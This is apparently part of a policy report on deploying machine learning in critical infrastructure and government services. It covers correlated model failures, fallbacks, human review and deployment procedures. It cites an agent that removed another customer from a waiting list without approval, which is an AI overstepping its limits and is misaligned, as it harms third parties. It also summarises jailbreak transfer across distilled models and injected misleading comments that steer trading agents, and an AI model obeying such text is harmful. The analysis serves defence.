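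### Attacks that work on several models

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for attacks in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. They counted how many different attack texts it takes to make every model in a group comply with a harmful request at least once. For eight models, the count would be eight if their weaknesses were entirely separate and one if a single text worked on all of them.

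| Group | Before distillation | After training on DeepSeek-R1's answers | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 texts | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Six models, five of them from one family | 3.3 texts | 3.1 | 1.7 |

Even before distillation, some texts compromised more than one model. After distillation, fewer than two texts were enough, on average, to compromise all six models in the smaller group. Testing each model separately would have missed much of this change. In another group of ten small models, a version of the group measure fell by 15%, while the average resistance of individual models fell by 5%.

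The attackers had full access to the models, which outsiders would not have with a closed commercial model. The results also compare models before and after extra training, and some of the decline may come from the training itself, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. The experiment still gives a government a reason to ask suppliers which other models' answers they used to train their own.

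How much a second model helps against attacks depends on what the attacker needs to achieve. If 20 agencies use different models, an attacker may need several texts to fool them all. If one agency requires two models to agree before it pays a claim, the attacker needs a letter that fools both. But if either model can approve the claim alone, the second one makes the agency less safe, because the attacker can keep trying until a letter reaches the weaker model.

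Different models can also fail together because they read the same false information. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues gave every trading agent the same eight comments, which claimed that the asset's displayed value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to use a lower figure. When all the traders were language models, the price strayed from the true value five to seven times as far as it did with traders who bought and sold at random. With harmless comments, the models did better than the random traders.

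Each of these simulations used only one language model, so none directly tested a mixture of models. However, the same comments misled two Claude models and a Gemini model in separate runs, so a mixture would probably have done badly too. This means two flood forecasts from different suppliers give a government little protection if both depend on one rainfall feed and someone falsifies it.

### When a supplier's service stops

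A second supplier is more useful against loss of service, because an outage at one company usually doesn't affect another's computers. Staff also notice an outage at once and can switch.

Suppose each of two services is unavailable for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours. If the outages are independent, both services are down together for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each service's downtime comes from outages at a cloud company that both use, they are down together for about four and a half hours. That is about 20 times as long, but having a second supplier still removes about 90% of the downtime. By comparison, in the earlier example of two models checking each other, a correlation of 0.3 left a third of the mistakes undetected.

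These figures are invented, and the main experiments do not cover outages. Ron and colleagues, for instance, state that theirs does not cover network failures. The case for a second supplier rests instead on incidents such as the federal order against Anthropic in February 2026. An agency could have moved its work to another company's model if it had already tested that model and had it under contract. If it had only identified an alternative, it would still have had to buy it, connect it to the case files and check its answers.

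The agency also needs to know what the two suppliers share. Two models can run in the same data centre or reach the agency through the same contractor, and in either case one fault can make both unavailable. The PHP flaws exposed websites built with rival products for a similar reason.

### Choosing a kind of diversity

The benefit depends on how the operator connects the systems.

| Arrangement | Mistakes | Attacks | Outages |
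|---|---|---|---|
| Second model on standby | No help while the first is running | No help while the first is running | Helps, unless both share a host |
| Two models must agree, and a person settles differences | Staff see mistakes that only one model makes | One text must fool both | If either stops, so do automatic decisions |
| Majority vote of three models | Outvotes a mistake that only one makes | One text must fool two | Two can continue without the third |
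| One model, with a fixed rule limiting what it can do | Blocks any action that breaks the rule | Text cannot change the rule | The rule still works if it runs locally |

Requiring models to agree is most useful where the operator has a safe way to stop. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system in Gothenburg that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. A benefits agency can send a letter to a caseworker when its models disagree about it. An ambulance service has no such safe option, because holding a call while two models disagree could lead to a death.

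In the last row of the table, the second method does not use machine learning. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that such methods can restore independence for the types of fault they cover. Ghanem's examples come from software security, where a conventional program can check for known kinds of flaw, or a mathematical proof can establish that code meets its specification. Neither relies on a standard of correctness learned from the public web.

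In flood warning, the second method could be the old rule that alerts the duty officer when the river passes four metres. It gives less notice than a forecast, but it does not depend on the forecast's training data, and a misleading email cannot affect it. The rule needs its own gauge, because if it shared one with the model, a broken gauge would make both fail. For benefits, a cap on payments would stop a large fraudulent payment but would not help a family that the model had wrongly turned down.

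The support for this approach is mostly reasoning about what the two methods have in common, because none of the experiments described here paired a language model with a fixed rule. Knight and Leveson's programs also failed together, even though they contained no machine learning. All 27 programmers were solving the same difficult problem from the same document. A second method is more likely to fail differently if it uses separate data and does a simpler job, such as enforcing a limit, although it cannot correct a limit that someone set wrongly.

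Using different models also costs money and takes staff time. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) says that N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as one, and that language models have made extra versions much cheaper to write. But an agency that sends every letter to two hosted models still pays for both, tests every update to each, and has two companies holding claimants' data. In the example at the start of this section, its staff would also review 67 letters in every 1,000, and the first model would have been right on half of them.

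Before paying for a second model as a checker, the agency should measure how well the second model detects the first model's mistakes. Ghanem suggests comparing how often the checker misses errors the first model actually made with how often it misses errors from an independent source. If it misses 30% of the first model's errors and 10% of the independent ones, the two models share a weakness that a general accuracy score would not show.

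Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to detect shared errors when nobody knows the right answers. For example, staff can ask two models whether a claimant is over 65 and, in a separate question, whether the claimant is 65 or under. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must have made an error in common. The method misses errors where both models consistently give the same wrong age. Gorbett and colleagues tested it on models' written answers and, after correcting for a tendency to answer yes, detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors.

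Such tests can show that two models fail together too often, but they cannot establish extreme reliability. To be 95% confident that joint failures happen in fewer than one case in a million, an agency would need about three million representative test cases with no joint failures. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the levels that life-critical software requires. An operator that needs such reliability should not claim it by multiplying two suppliers' failure rates, because that calculation assumes the failures are independent.

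## Fallback, human oversight and the ability to reverse a deployment

Testing cannot prove that a model will never fail, so an operator needs a plan for when it does. A fallback is a tested way of carrying out the function when the machine-learning system is wrong or unavailable. Fail-safe design ensures that equipment moves to a state that does no immediate harm when something breaks. A deployment is reversible if the operator can permanently replace the system with the old method or another one, at a cost it can bear.

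If a railway's signalling software fails and every signal turns red, the design is fail-safe, because the trains stop before they can collide, but passengers can't travel. The railway has a fallback if its signallers can direct trains by radio, slowly, one at a time. The deployment is reversible if the company could remove the software next year and still find parts and engineers for the old equipment.

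A driverless taxi can also stop safely but fail to provide its service. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed 7,000 such intersections. But a car sometimes requests a confirmation check first, and Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that cars froze and caused traffic jams. The power cut had also knocked out mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen cars could block roads in an earthquake, flood or fire. A single event can both increase the number of cars that need help and cut the connection they need to get it.

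Fallbacks also become harder to use as the staff who know how to run them leave. A benefits agency may still have its manual for processing letters by hand years after the last clerk who used it retired.

### Fail-safe measures for operational technology

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners tell operators to make sure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. The advice is voluntary, and operators have to choose their own thresholds for switching back.

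A good threshold uses a measurement that arrives soon and does not come from the model. A forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand is easy to check because the company will find out the actual demand tomorrow. The agencies' fictional generator model, which predicts failures 30 days ahead, is harder to check. It can take a month to show that an alarm was false, and the company discovers a missed failure only when the generator breaks down.

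Suppose an electricity company reverts to its older forecast whenever the model's error exceeds 5% for three hours in a row, and in normal operation the error exceeds 5% in one hour out of 20. If hourly errors were independent, chance alone would cause about one needless switch a year. The true number would be higher, because large errors tend to occur in consecutive hours. The company should estimate that number from past data, because staff may disable a trigger that is usually wrong.

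The agencies also prefer one-way data flows, in which the plant sends data out to the model and the model has no standing connection back in. An attacker who takes over the model then can't use it to reach the pumps. This design also limits the level of use, because the model can't control anything automatically over a one-way link. A person has to carry its advice back to the control room, so bad advice can still reach the plant.

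If a model controls equipment, the operator can set bounds on what it may do. At a waterworks, for example, a model might choose the chlorine dose while an ordinary controller rejects any dose outside 0.5 to 2 milligrams per litre. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) points to ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that covers such non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. Bounds do not prevent mistakes inside the range, such as a dose of 0.5 when the water needs 1.5.

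CISA and its partners suggest that, as operators gain experience, they can replace fixed limits with software that detects anomalies. The software could catch subtler faults. But if it has also learned from data, the plant loses a check that was unlikely to fail in the same way as the model. Keeping the fixed limits and adding the software would be safer.

Operators also need a way to bypass the model. The agencies advise them to include the bypass in their existing safety and incident plans, list every component that relies on the AI, and negotiate control over turning off AI features. Without that list, an engineer who disconnects a forecasting model may unknowingly stop a scheduling program that uses its forecasts.

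Removing a model does not undo its past decisions, so a benefits office that discovers a fault still has to find the families it wrongly refused. The agencies recommend logging AI decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines, which would let the office find every case the model handled and decide it again.

### How many mistakes reviewers catch

The guidance also relies on people to notice when a model goes wrong, but experiments with medical staff suggest that people notice only some of the time.

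In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then reduced its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the second ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Afterwards, only six reported noticing that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

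In the last block, a physician could be right only by rejecting the system's answer. The physicians therefore caught 58% of its errors. That is far better than having no reviewer, but worse than physicians did without the system.

Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before seeing the system's, a technique called cognitive forcing that is meant to keep people thinking for themselves. The technique did not help. Their first answers stayed about as accurate when the system got worse, but they then changed some correct answers to match its wrong ones. In the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the system's answer first.

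The setting was artificial, since the system collapsed within 40 recordings and there was no patient to examine, and nearly half of the participants had no professional experience. But larger experiments had similar results. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing clinicians image-based explanations of the AI's advice did not significantly reduce this effect. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more when an output is harder to check. This is worrying for public functions, where operators often want a model because the problem is hard for people.

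Reviewers using a good model can also do worse than the model would alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* presents the argument that doctors often dismiss correct suggestions in favour of their first impressions. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the physicians scored 81% with a system that was right 90% of the time.

A simple calculation shows why this happens. Suppose a model gets 50 of every 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer catches 58% of those mistakes, as in the last heart-sound block, but also overturns 5% of the correct answers. The reviewer removes 29 mistakes and adds about 48, so the total rises from 50 to about 69. If e is the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and f the share of its correct answers that the reviewer overturns, review reduces the number of errors only when:

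e × c > (1 − e) × f

With a 5% error rate, this reviewer must overturn no more than about 3% of the model's correct answers to avoid making the results worse. With a 1% error rate, the limit is about 0.6%, so a more accurate model is harder for a reviewer to improve on.

The reviewer may still be worth having as insurance against a fault in the model. If a fault makes the model wrong half the time, the same reviewer cuts the errors from 500 in 1,000 to 235. If all errors do equal harm, review is worthwhile if the model is faulty for more than about 6.5% of cases. An automatic threshold that quickly switched off the faulty model would do better. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think that hospitals and developers, who can monitor results across many patients, may be better able to spot a malfunction than a doctor treating one patient under time pressure.

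### When a reviewer adds information

A reviewer is most useful when they have evidence the model lacks. An engineer can feel a generator vibrating or read a separate temperature sensor, and CISA and its partners recommend training staff to make these checks. A caseworker can telephone the claimant. A caseworker who sees only the model's summary of a letter can judge whether the summary is plausible, but cannot tell whether it left out a line about a disability.

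Reviewers also need time. If a caseworker has to approve 400 decisions in a seven-hour day, each one gets 63 seconds, which is too short to read a letter and check it against the file, so the approval adds little beyond a signature. *From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that a clinician's presence is not enough without the knowledge and attention to judge the output, the authority to overrule it and a real opportunity to step in. A caseworker who must justify every disagreement in writing, but no approvals, has the formal authority to overrule the system but is discouraged from using it.

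An agency can measure whether its reviewers improve decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting both the errors corrected and the right decisions changed to wrong ones. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* suggests training with simulations that include deliberately wrong recommendations. A benefits agency could add wrong recommendations to old cases and have its staff review them. If staff approved 15 of 20 wrong recommendations, the agency should treat the model's decisions as automatic when it assesses the risk, even though a person signs each one.

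People can also set the values a system uses to compare options. DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, proposed that machines list the options, possible results and their probabilities, while commanders decide how much each result is worth. A commander might value destroying an enemy aircraft carrier at 1,000 points and losing a fighter jet at −500. Commanders could set these values in advance so that the system could act at machine speed when necessary.

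An ambulance service could similarly decide how many needless dispatches it would accept to avoid missing one cardiac arrest. People should make that judgement, and they can make it carefully beforehand instead of in 63 seconds. But deciding beforehand does not protect against a wrong probability. If the model puts the chance of cardiac arrest at 1% when it is really 60%, the service, following its own rule, will send the ambulance to someone else.

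### Whether staff keep their skills

A manual fallback works only if staff can still do the job. The best-known evidence that AI may weaken their performance comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after, 1,443 in total. The 19 doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

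The share of these examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is equivalent to finding adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000.

This was an observational study, so other changes may explain some of the fall. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the first, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they look for growths. Busier doctors might have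 spent less time looking.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only the trends are comparable with the Polish figures.

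| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while still using AI on other days |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was removed |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was removed |

Neither Norwegian group was significantly better or worse after giving up AI than before using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm seen in Poland may disappear after doctors stop using the software. If so, staff would do worst early in an outage, when they are still used to the software's help, and recover if the outage goes on. But the experienced Norwegian doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

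The Polish figures also show how an operator could misjudge a model's benefit. In the second period, doctors' adenoma detection rate was 2.9 percentage points higher with AI than without it. But their rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than their rate before AI was introduced, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Operators should therefore measure their staff's performance before they install a model.

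Neither study covers people who learned the job with AI from the start. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand. Within a few years, a control room that installs a model today could have operators who have never worked without one.

### Running without machine learning for a stated time

These difficulties support a rule that a critical function should use machine learning only if the function can run without it for a stated time. Any model may be wrong or unavailable, and the operator often cannot control for how long, because the repair depends on a supplier or on removing an attacker. The stated time should therefore be at least as long as it would take to repair or replace the model. A regulator can also test whether the function runs that long without the model.

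In *CI Fortify* (2025), Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, asks operators of critical infrastructure to be able to cut their vital systems off from the internet and all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. It also asks them to be able to rebuild those systems completely. While the systems are cut off, the agency expects staff to do by hand most of the automated work that normally passes between them and other networks.

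An operator that can do this can also manage without a model hosted elsewhere. But a model on the plant's own computers would keep running, so the operator has to switch it off to test running the plant without it.

Later advice from the Australian Signals Directorate, *CI Fortify* (2026), adds a target level of service. Operators identify critical customers, such as military sites, and base the target on what those customers need, for example in megawatts or gallons of water a day. They then plan to cut connections in stages, with triggers defined in advance. The agency recommends regularly testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some can miss dependencies. An operator could withdraw a model from automatic control in similar stages, first having a person review its decisions, then using it only for advice, and finally turning it off.

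A fallback that works in a short drill may not last through a long outage. If running a plant by hand requires six people on duty at all times, the plant needs 1,008 hours of work a week, or about 27 people working 38 hours each. A company with ten trained operators might pass a weekend exercise but could not keep going for three months.

The main objection to building infrastructure that can run properly without outside connections is cost. ComplexDiscovery's *CISA's CI Fortify Rewrites the Disconnection Playbook for Critical Infrastructure* reports that Richard Forno, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, considers such infrastructure very expensive to build. The Australian Signals Directorate itself accepts that complete physical isolation may not be feasible for organisations that depend on internet-facing services or widely scattered sites.

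### When the alternative is slower, costlier or impossible

A slower fallback can be good enough if the operator knows how long people can wait. Suppose a benefits agency receives 2,000 letters each working day and its staff can process only 1,200 without the model. The backlog grows by 800 letters a day, so after 15 working days it reaches 12,000, and a new letter will wait ten working days. If that is the longest a claimant can safely wait, the agency can run without the model for three weeks. If only a quarter of the letters affect this month's payments, staff can deal with those first and keep up with them for much longer, while the others wait.

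Some fallbacks cost more to run than the model they replace. Suppose an electricity company with 10,000 megawatts of demand uses a model that forecasts demand with a typical error of 2%, compared with 3% for its older method. If the company keeps reserves of three times the typical error, it needs 600 megawatts with the model and 900 with the older method. At an assumed price of $10 per megawatt per hour, returning to the older method for 90 days would cost about $6.5 million more. A large company can probably afford that, provided the power stations that supply the extra reserves still exist. If it closed them to save money because the model had made them unnecessary, it could not reopen them quickly enough to fall back on the older method.

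People can't take over some functions. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing loads on an electricity grid within milliseconds, which is too fast for people. But the rule requires only that the function can run without machine learning, so the fallback can be conventional automation. Simple relays can disconnect some customers when the grid's frequency falls too far. This protects the rest of the grid but causes local blackouts, so the company should state how many customers it would disconnect and for how long.

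Staff may also no longer be able to do all the work manually, even if they once could. If a hospital has doubled its scanning since it bought a model, its radiologists may be unable to read every scan unaided, and it cannot train more radiologists during an outage. It could still follow the rule for emergency scans if it kept enough radiologists to read those. If it has too few even for that, it should rebuild that capacity before using the model for more of the work.

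The rule should not stop a government from using a model to provide something new. For example, a flood model might give five days' warning where the older forecast gives two. If the model fails, a town that can evacuate in two days loses only the extra notice. The town starts to depend on the model when officials adopt an evacuation plan that takes five days.

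## Procedures for deciding whether to deploy

An operator with a working fallback still has to decide whether to use machine learning, and for how much of the job. Researchers and government agencies have published several procedures for this decision. Some have the operator weigh the gains from a system against the harm it could do, while others rule out certain uses regardless of the gains.

### The suitability test

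Marcus Comiter proposed a suitability test in his 2019 Belfer Center paper. Before building a system, an organisation answers five questions:

- Value: what would the system add?
- Ease of attack: how easily could an adversary attack it?
- Damage: what harm would an attack do?
- Opportunity cost: what would the organisation lose by not deploying it?
- Alternatives: could something other than AI do the job?

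Comiter accepts that any estimate of value will be subjective, but the organisation should be able to justify its estimate to an auditor. To judge ease of attack, assessors consider whether outsiders could obtain the training data or compile a similar dataset, as an enemy air force could by recording its own aircraft. Assessors now have more reference material than they did in 2019, including a draft taxonomy released in November by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026). It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, with particular attention to agents.

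Damage covers both the likelihood of an attack and its consequences. Comiter suggests staging mock attacks and consulting outsiders such as the police and academics. He sees no reason to choose AI for the sake of innovation if another method does a similar job at a similar cost. The lack of a reasonable alternative counts in favour of AI, even when attackers could fool it.

The test determines whether AI should be used with full autonomy, with some degree of human oversight, or not at all. This is more useful than a yes-or-no answer because a benefits agency that should not let a model refuse claims might still let it sort incoming mail.

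Comiter's example is a filter that removes extremist posts from a social network. The filter is valuable and easy to attack. He argues that an attack would at worst make it useless, leaving the network no worse off than with no filter. People could not check so many posts each day, so there is no real alternative. He concludes that the job suits AI, but he would still have staff audit some posts by hand and review more if the audit suggested an attack.

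The example shows that a system can be easy to attack and still be worth deploying. But Comiter's estimate of the damage is too low if the filter replaced something. A network that dismissed 500 moderators when it installed the filter would be worse off after a successful attack than it was when it had the moderators. An attacker might also make the filter delete legitimate posts, such as flood warnings. A model used in a critical function usually does replace something, because somebody was already supplying the water or paying the benefits.

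The five questions also overlap. If a model is worth $40 million a year and the best alternative is worth $25 million, an organisation that refuses the model gives up $15 million a year, before allowing for risk. An assessor can use that one figure to answer the questions about value, opportunity cost and alternatives, but adding it to the $40 million would count the same benefit twice. Comiter points to the cost analyses of the US road safety regulator as a possible guide but gives no formula for combining the answers, so two careful assessors could agree on every answer and still recommend different levels of use.

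Comiter was writing about attacks, so he did not ask what happens if the model makes an ordinary mistake or the supplier withdraws it. An operator can cover these cases by assessing the potential damage separately for error, attack and loss of service.

Comiter wants regulators to write specific tests for the sectors that need close oversight and general guidelines for the rest. After an attack, regulators could treat a company more leniently if it had carried out the test in good faith. This would encourage companies to test, but it would also reward paperwork written to support a decision already made. To discourage this, a regulator could ask a company to show at least one case in which the test led it to use less AI than it had planned.

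### What the model has to beat

CISA and its partners, in their December 2025 guidance on operational technology, advise operators to check whether an established tool would do the job. Operators should compare that tool with an AI system on security, performance, complexity, cost and safety. They should also ask whether they have the staff and equipment to maintain an AI system.

The agencies' own worked example does little to follow this advice. Their fictional assessment of a model that predicts generator failures sets measurable targets for the benefits but lists only one risk, that the company might replace equipment too early. Missing a failure would be more dangerous, but the assessment covers that only indirectly, by requiring "reliable" detection. It does not address what would happen if the vendor stopped the service.

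Sometimes the best alternative to automating a task is to stop doing it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, suggests that before organisations hand a low-value process to an AI agent, they consider cutting it. A benefits office that wants an agent to chase claimants for a missing form might find that it no longer needs the form.

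For many government decisions, the alternative to a machine learning model is a person. Coglianese wrote *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning* for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on their procedures. He argues that officials should compare a model with real human decision-making, including the effects of fatigue and bias, but only after checking three preconditions.

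The first is a goal precise enough to state mathematically, which is hard to define well. US regulators once set standards for medicine packaging that aimed only to keep children out. Adults found the packages so hard to open that many left them open, and the regulators had to redefine the goal. A model trained to meet the original goal would have made the same mistake.

The agency also needs plenty of data on similar cases. Coglianese thinks such data are more likely to exist for X-rays of miners claiming black lung benefits than for asylum claims, where each applicant's fear of persecution may have a different basis. Finally, the data must reflect current conditions, because a model that forecasts employment using data from ordinary years may do badly in a pandemic.

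Language models have changed the second precondition. An agency can now give asylum files to a pretrained model without any training examples of its own. But it still needs past cases with reliable answers to find out how often the model is wrong, and for asylum claims those are as scarce as ever. This shortage used to prevent bad deployments, but now an agency may deploy a bad model and not notice its errors.

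To weigh the two options, Coglianese considers the test US courts use to decide whether a government procedure is fair. The test, from the Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*, balances the cost to the government, the gain in accuracy and the private interests at stake. He thinks it would nearly always favour a well-designed model, since the model would probably be cheaper and more accurate. A full cost-benefit analysis would cover more effects, but it would have to measure them all in a common unit. Officials may find no sensible way to do this for a system that makes fewer mistakes overall but more against a racial group that has suffered discrimination.

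Coglianese prefers a table in which officials rate each option as plus, minus or mixed on each criterion. This is practical for most government work, but it leaves out too much for a critical function, because a minus for "serious failure" looks the same whether the failure would cost $800 million or $2.5 billion. He also treats a model that only informs officials as an easier case. In the heart-sound experiment, however, physicians changed correct answers to match a failing system, which is a reason to assess advisory models nearly as carefully as models that make decisions.

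### Uses ruled out in advance

Some guidance sets limits that no benefit can override. CISA and its partners, for example, advise against letting language models make safety decisions, because these models can invent plausible but false information. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further for agents, advising organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

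The same agencies acknowledge that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence. Later in the document, they recommend that several agents agree on any high-stakes action and that a person approve it. Only operators who use agents for more than low-risk tasks would need that advice, so the agencies apparently expect some operators to ignore the limit.

A hypothetical scenario shows how a task can become riskier after approval. An organisation gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents gradually come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent had permission for everything it did.

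Low-risk tasks are hard to recognise. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a real incident in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it. An operator might well class such a request as low-risk, but the same action on a hospital's waiting list could delay another patient's operation.

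NIST has been more encouraging. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced that NIST would develop a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, adapting its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to that field. The note's first example of a suitable system is an agent that responds to cyberattacks autonomously, within guardrails that engineers have tested. To stop an intrusion, such an agent might have to disconnect machines, which is hard to describe as low-risk in a power station. CISA and the National Security Agency endorsed the low-risk rule the following month, so an American operator can cite one part of the government for deploying such an agent and another part against it. The two positions are compatible only if the guardrails are strict, for example if the agent may isolate an office laptop but not a control-room computer.

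The profile is unfinished. In April, NIST (2026) invited operators and suppliers to join a group to comment on it, but appears not to have released a draft by early December. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the general framework, with "super intelligence" replacing "AI" in the name. The profile may therefore need changes to fit the new framework before operators can use it.

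### What the procedures leave out

The table compares what each procedure has operators consider. The entries for Sheh and Stanley are only plans.

| Procedure | Inputs | Suppliers | Correlated failure | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfer Center suitability test | Whether attackers could get or rebuild the data | Not among the five questions | A passing mention of monoculture | Whether an alternative exists |
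| CISA and partners, operational technology | Data quality, data protection, prompt injection | Contract terms, list of components, hosting | Cascades, but not many operators sharing a model | Thresholds for returning to non-AI methods |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, agents | Checking and filtering what agents read | Approved list of tools and versions | Cascades among connected agents | Stopping safely, restoring an earlier version |
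| Coglianese's preconditions | Whether enough relevant data exist | Skills and computing, which contractors may provide | Not included | Human process used for comparison |
| Sheh and Stanley, NIST profile | Resistance to hostile inputs | Visibility across the supply chain | Not mentioned | Gradual loss of performance, safe shutdown |

The advice from CISA and its partners is most useful on suppliers. They advise operators to find out where a vendor hosts its models and whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. They also say a vendor should tell its customers if it discovers that its AI can give improper advice. The agencies warn that foreign companies may have to obey their own governments, even against a customer's interests.

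Comiter asks whether there is another method to fall back on, but not whether the company could still use it by the time the model fails. Restoring an earlier version of an agent, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest, helps after a bad update but not if the supplier has withdrawn every version. CISA and its partners come closest to a real fallback with their thresholds for switching back, but they don't say how long an operator should be able to keep working after the switch.

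The largest omission in these procedures is correlated failure. Comiter mentions that keeping people involved can avoid dependence on "a potentially compromised monoculture", but none of his five questions would reveal one. The agencies' guidance on agents describes how one agent's false output can spread to connected agents. It also recommends having several agents agree before a moderately risky action, but does not warn that agents built on the same model may all approve the same mistake.

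The omission is understandable, because these procedures are for a single organisation, which can see only its own systems. It can still ask its supplier how many other critical operators use the same version, and ask its neighbours whether they could help if everyone lost the model on the same day. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI helps to run the power grid but also needs power, water and telecommunications. An assessor could check this dependency too. An electricity company should therefore find out whether a blackout would cut off the data centre hosting the model it needs to restore power.

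### A choice in numbers

An invented example shows how much the answer to that question can matter. Suppose a water company is choosing between machine learning and conventional software to control its pumps. Machine learning would bring benefits of $40 million a year, with a 1% chance each year of a serious failure. Conventional software would bring benefits of $25 million a year, with a 0.2% chance. A serious failure of either would cause $800 million in damage.

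If B is the yearly benefit, p the yearly chance of a serious failure and D the damage it does, each option is worth, on average:

B − p × D

Machine learning is worth 40 − 0.01 × 800, or $32 million a year. Conventional software is worth 25 − 0.002 × 800, or $23.4 million. The company should choose machine learning, even though it is five times as likely to fail.

Now suppose the neighbouring water companies use the same model, and a fault would stop all of them together. The model's benefits and its chance of failure are the same as before, but none of the companies could lend the others repair crews or water tankers, so the damage to this company's customers would rise to $2.5 billion. Machine learning would then be worth only $15 million a year, and conventional software would be the better choice.

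The choice changes when the damage reaches $1.66 billion, the value of D at which 40 − 0.01D equals 23.4. If half of the model's failures coincided with its neighbours' failures, the average damage would be $1.65 billion, and the options would be almost equal.

A tested fallback can change the decision again. Suppose it costs $4 million a year to keep the old controls ready and staff trained to use them, and that this limits the damage from a shared failure to $900 million.

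| Option, in $ millions | Yearly benefit | Chance of serious failure | Damage | Average yearly value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional software | 25 | 0.2% | 800 | 23.4 |
| Machine learning, fails alone | 40 | 1% | 800 | 32 |
| Machine learning, fails with others | 40 | 1% | 2,500 | 15 |
| The same, with a tested fallback | 36 | 1% | 900 | 27 |

The fallback raises the average value of machine learning from $15 million to $27 million, enough to make it the best choice. In most years the fallback would still look like a waste, since it costs $4 million and the company would probably never use it.

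Mistakes about the benefit can matter as much as mistakes about the damage. If machine learning brought in $31 million a year instead of $40 million, it would be a worse choice than conventional software even when it failed alone. A company should be as sceptical of a vendor's estimate of savings as of its estimate of reliability.

The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. A company that had to pay for only the first $800 million of damage would choose machine learning in every case, and its customers would bear any losses above that amount.

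### When nobody knows the probabilities

In practice, nobody could know that the chance of a serious failure is 1% a year. A one-year trial would hardly help, because it has a 99% chance of passing without a serious failure if the true figure is 1%, and a 95% chance if it is 5%.

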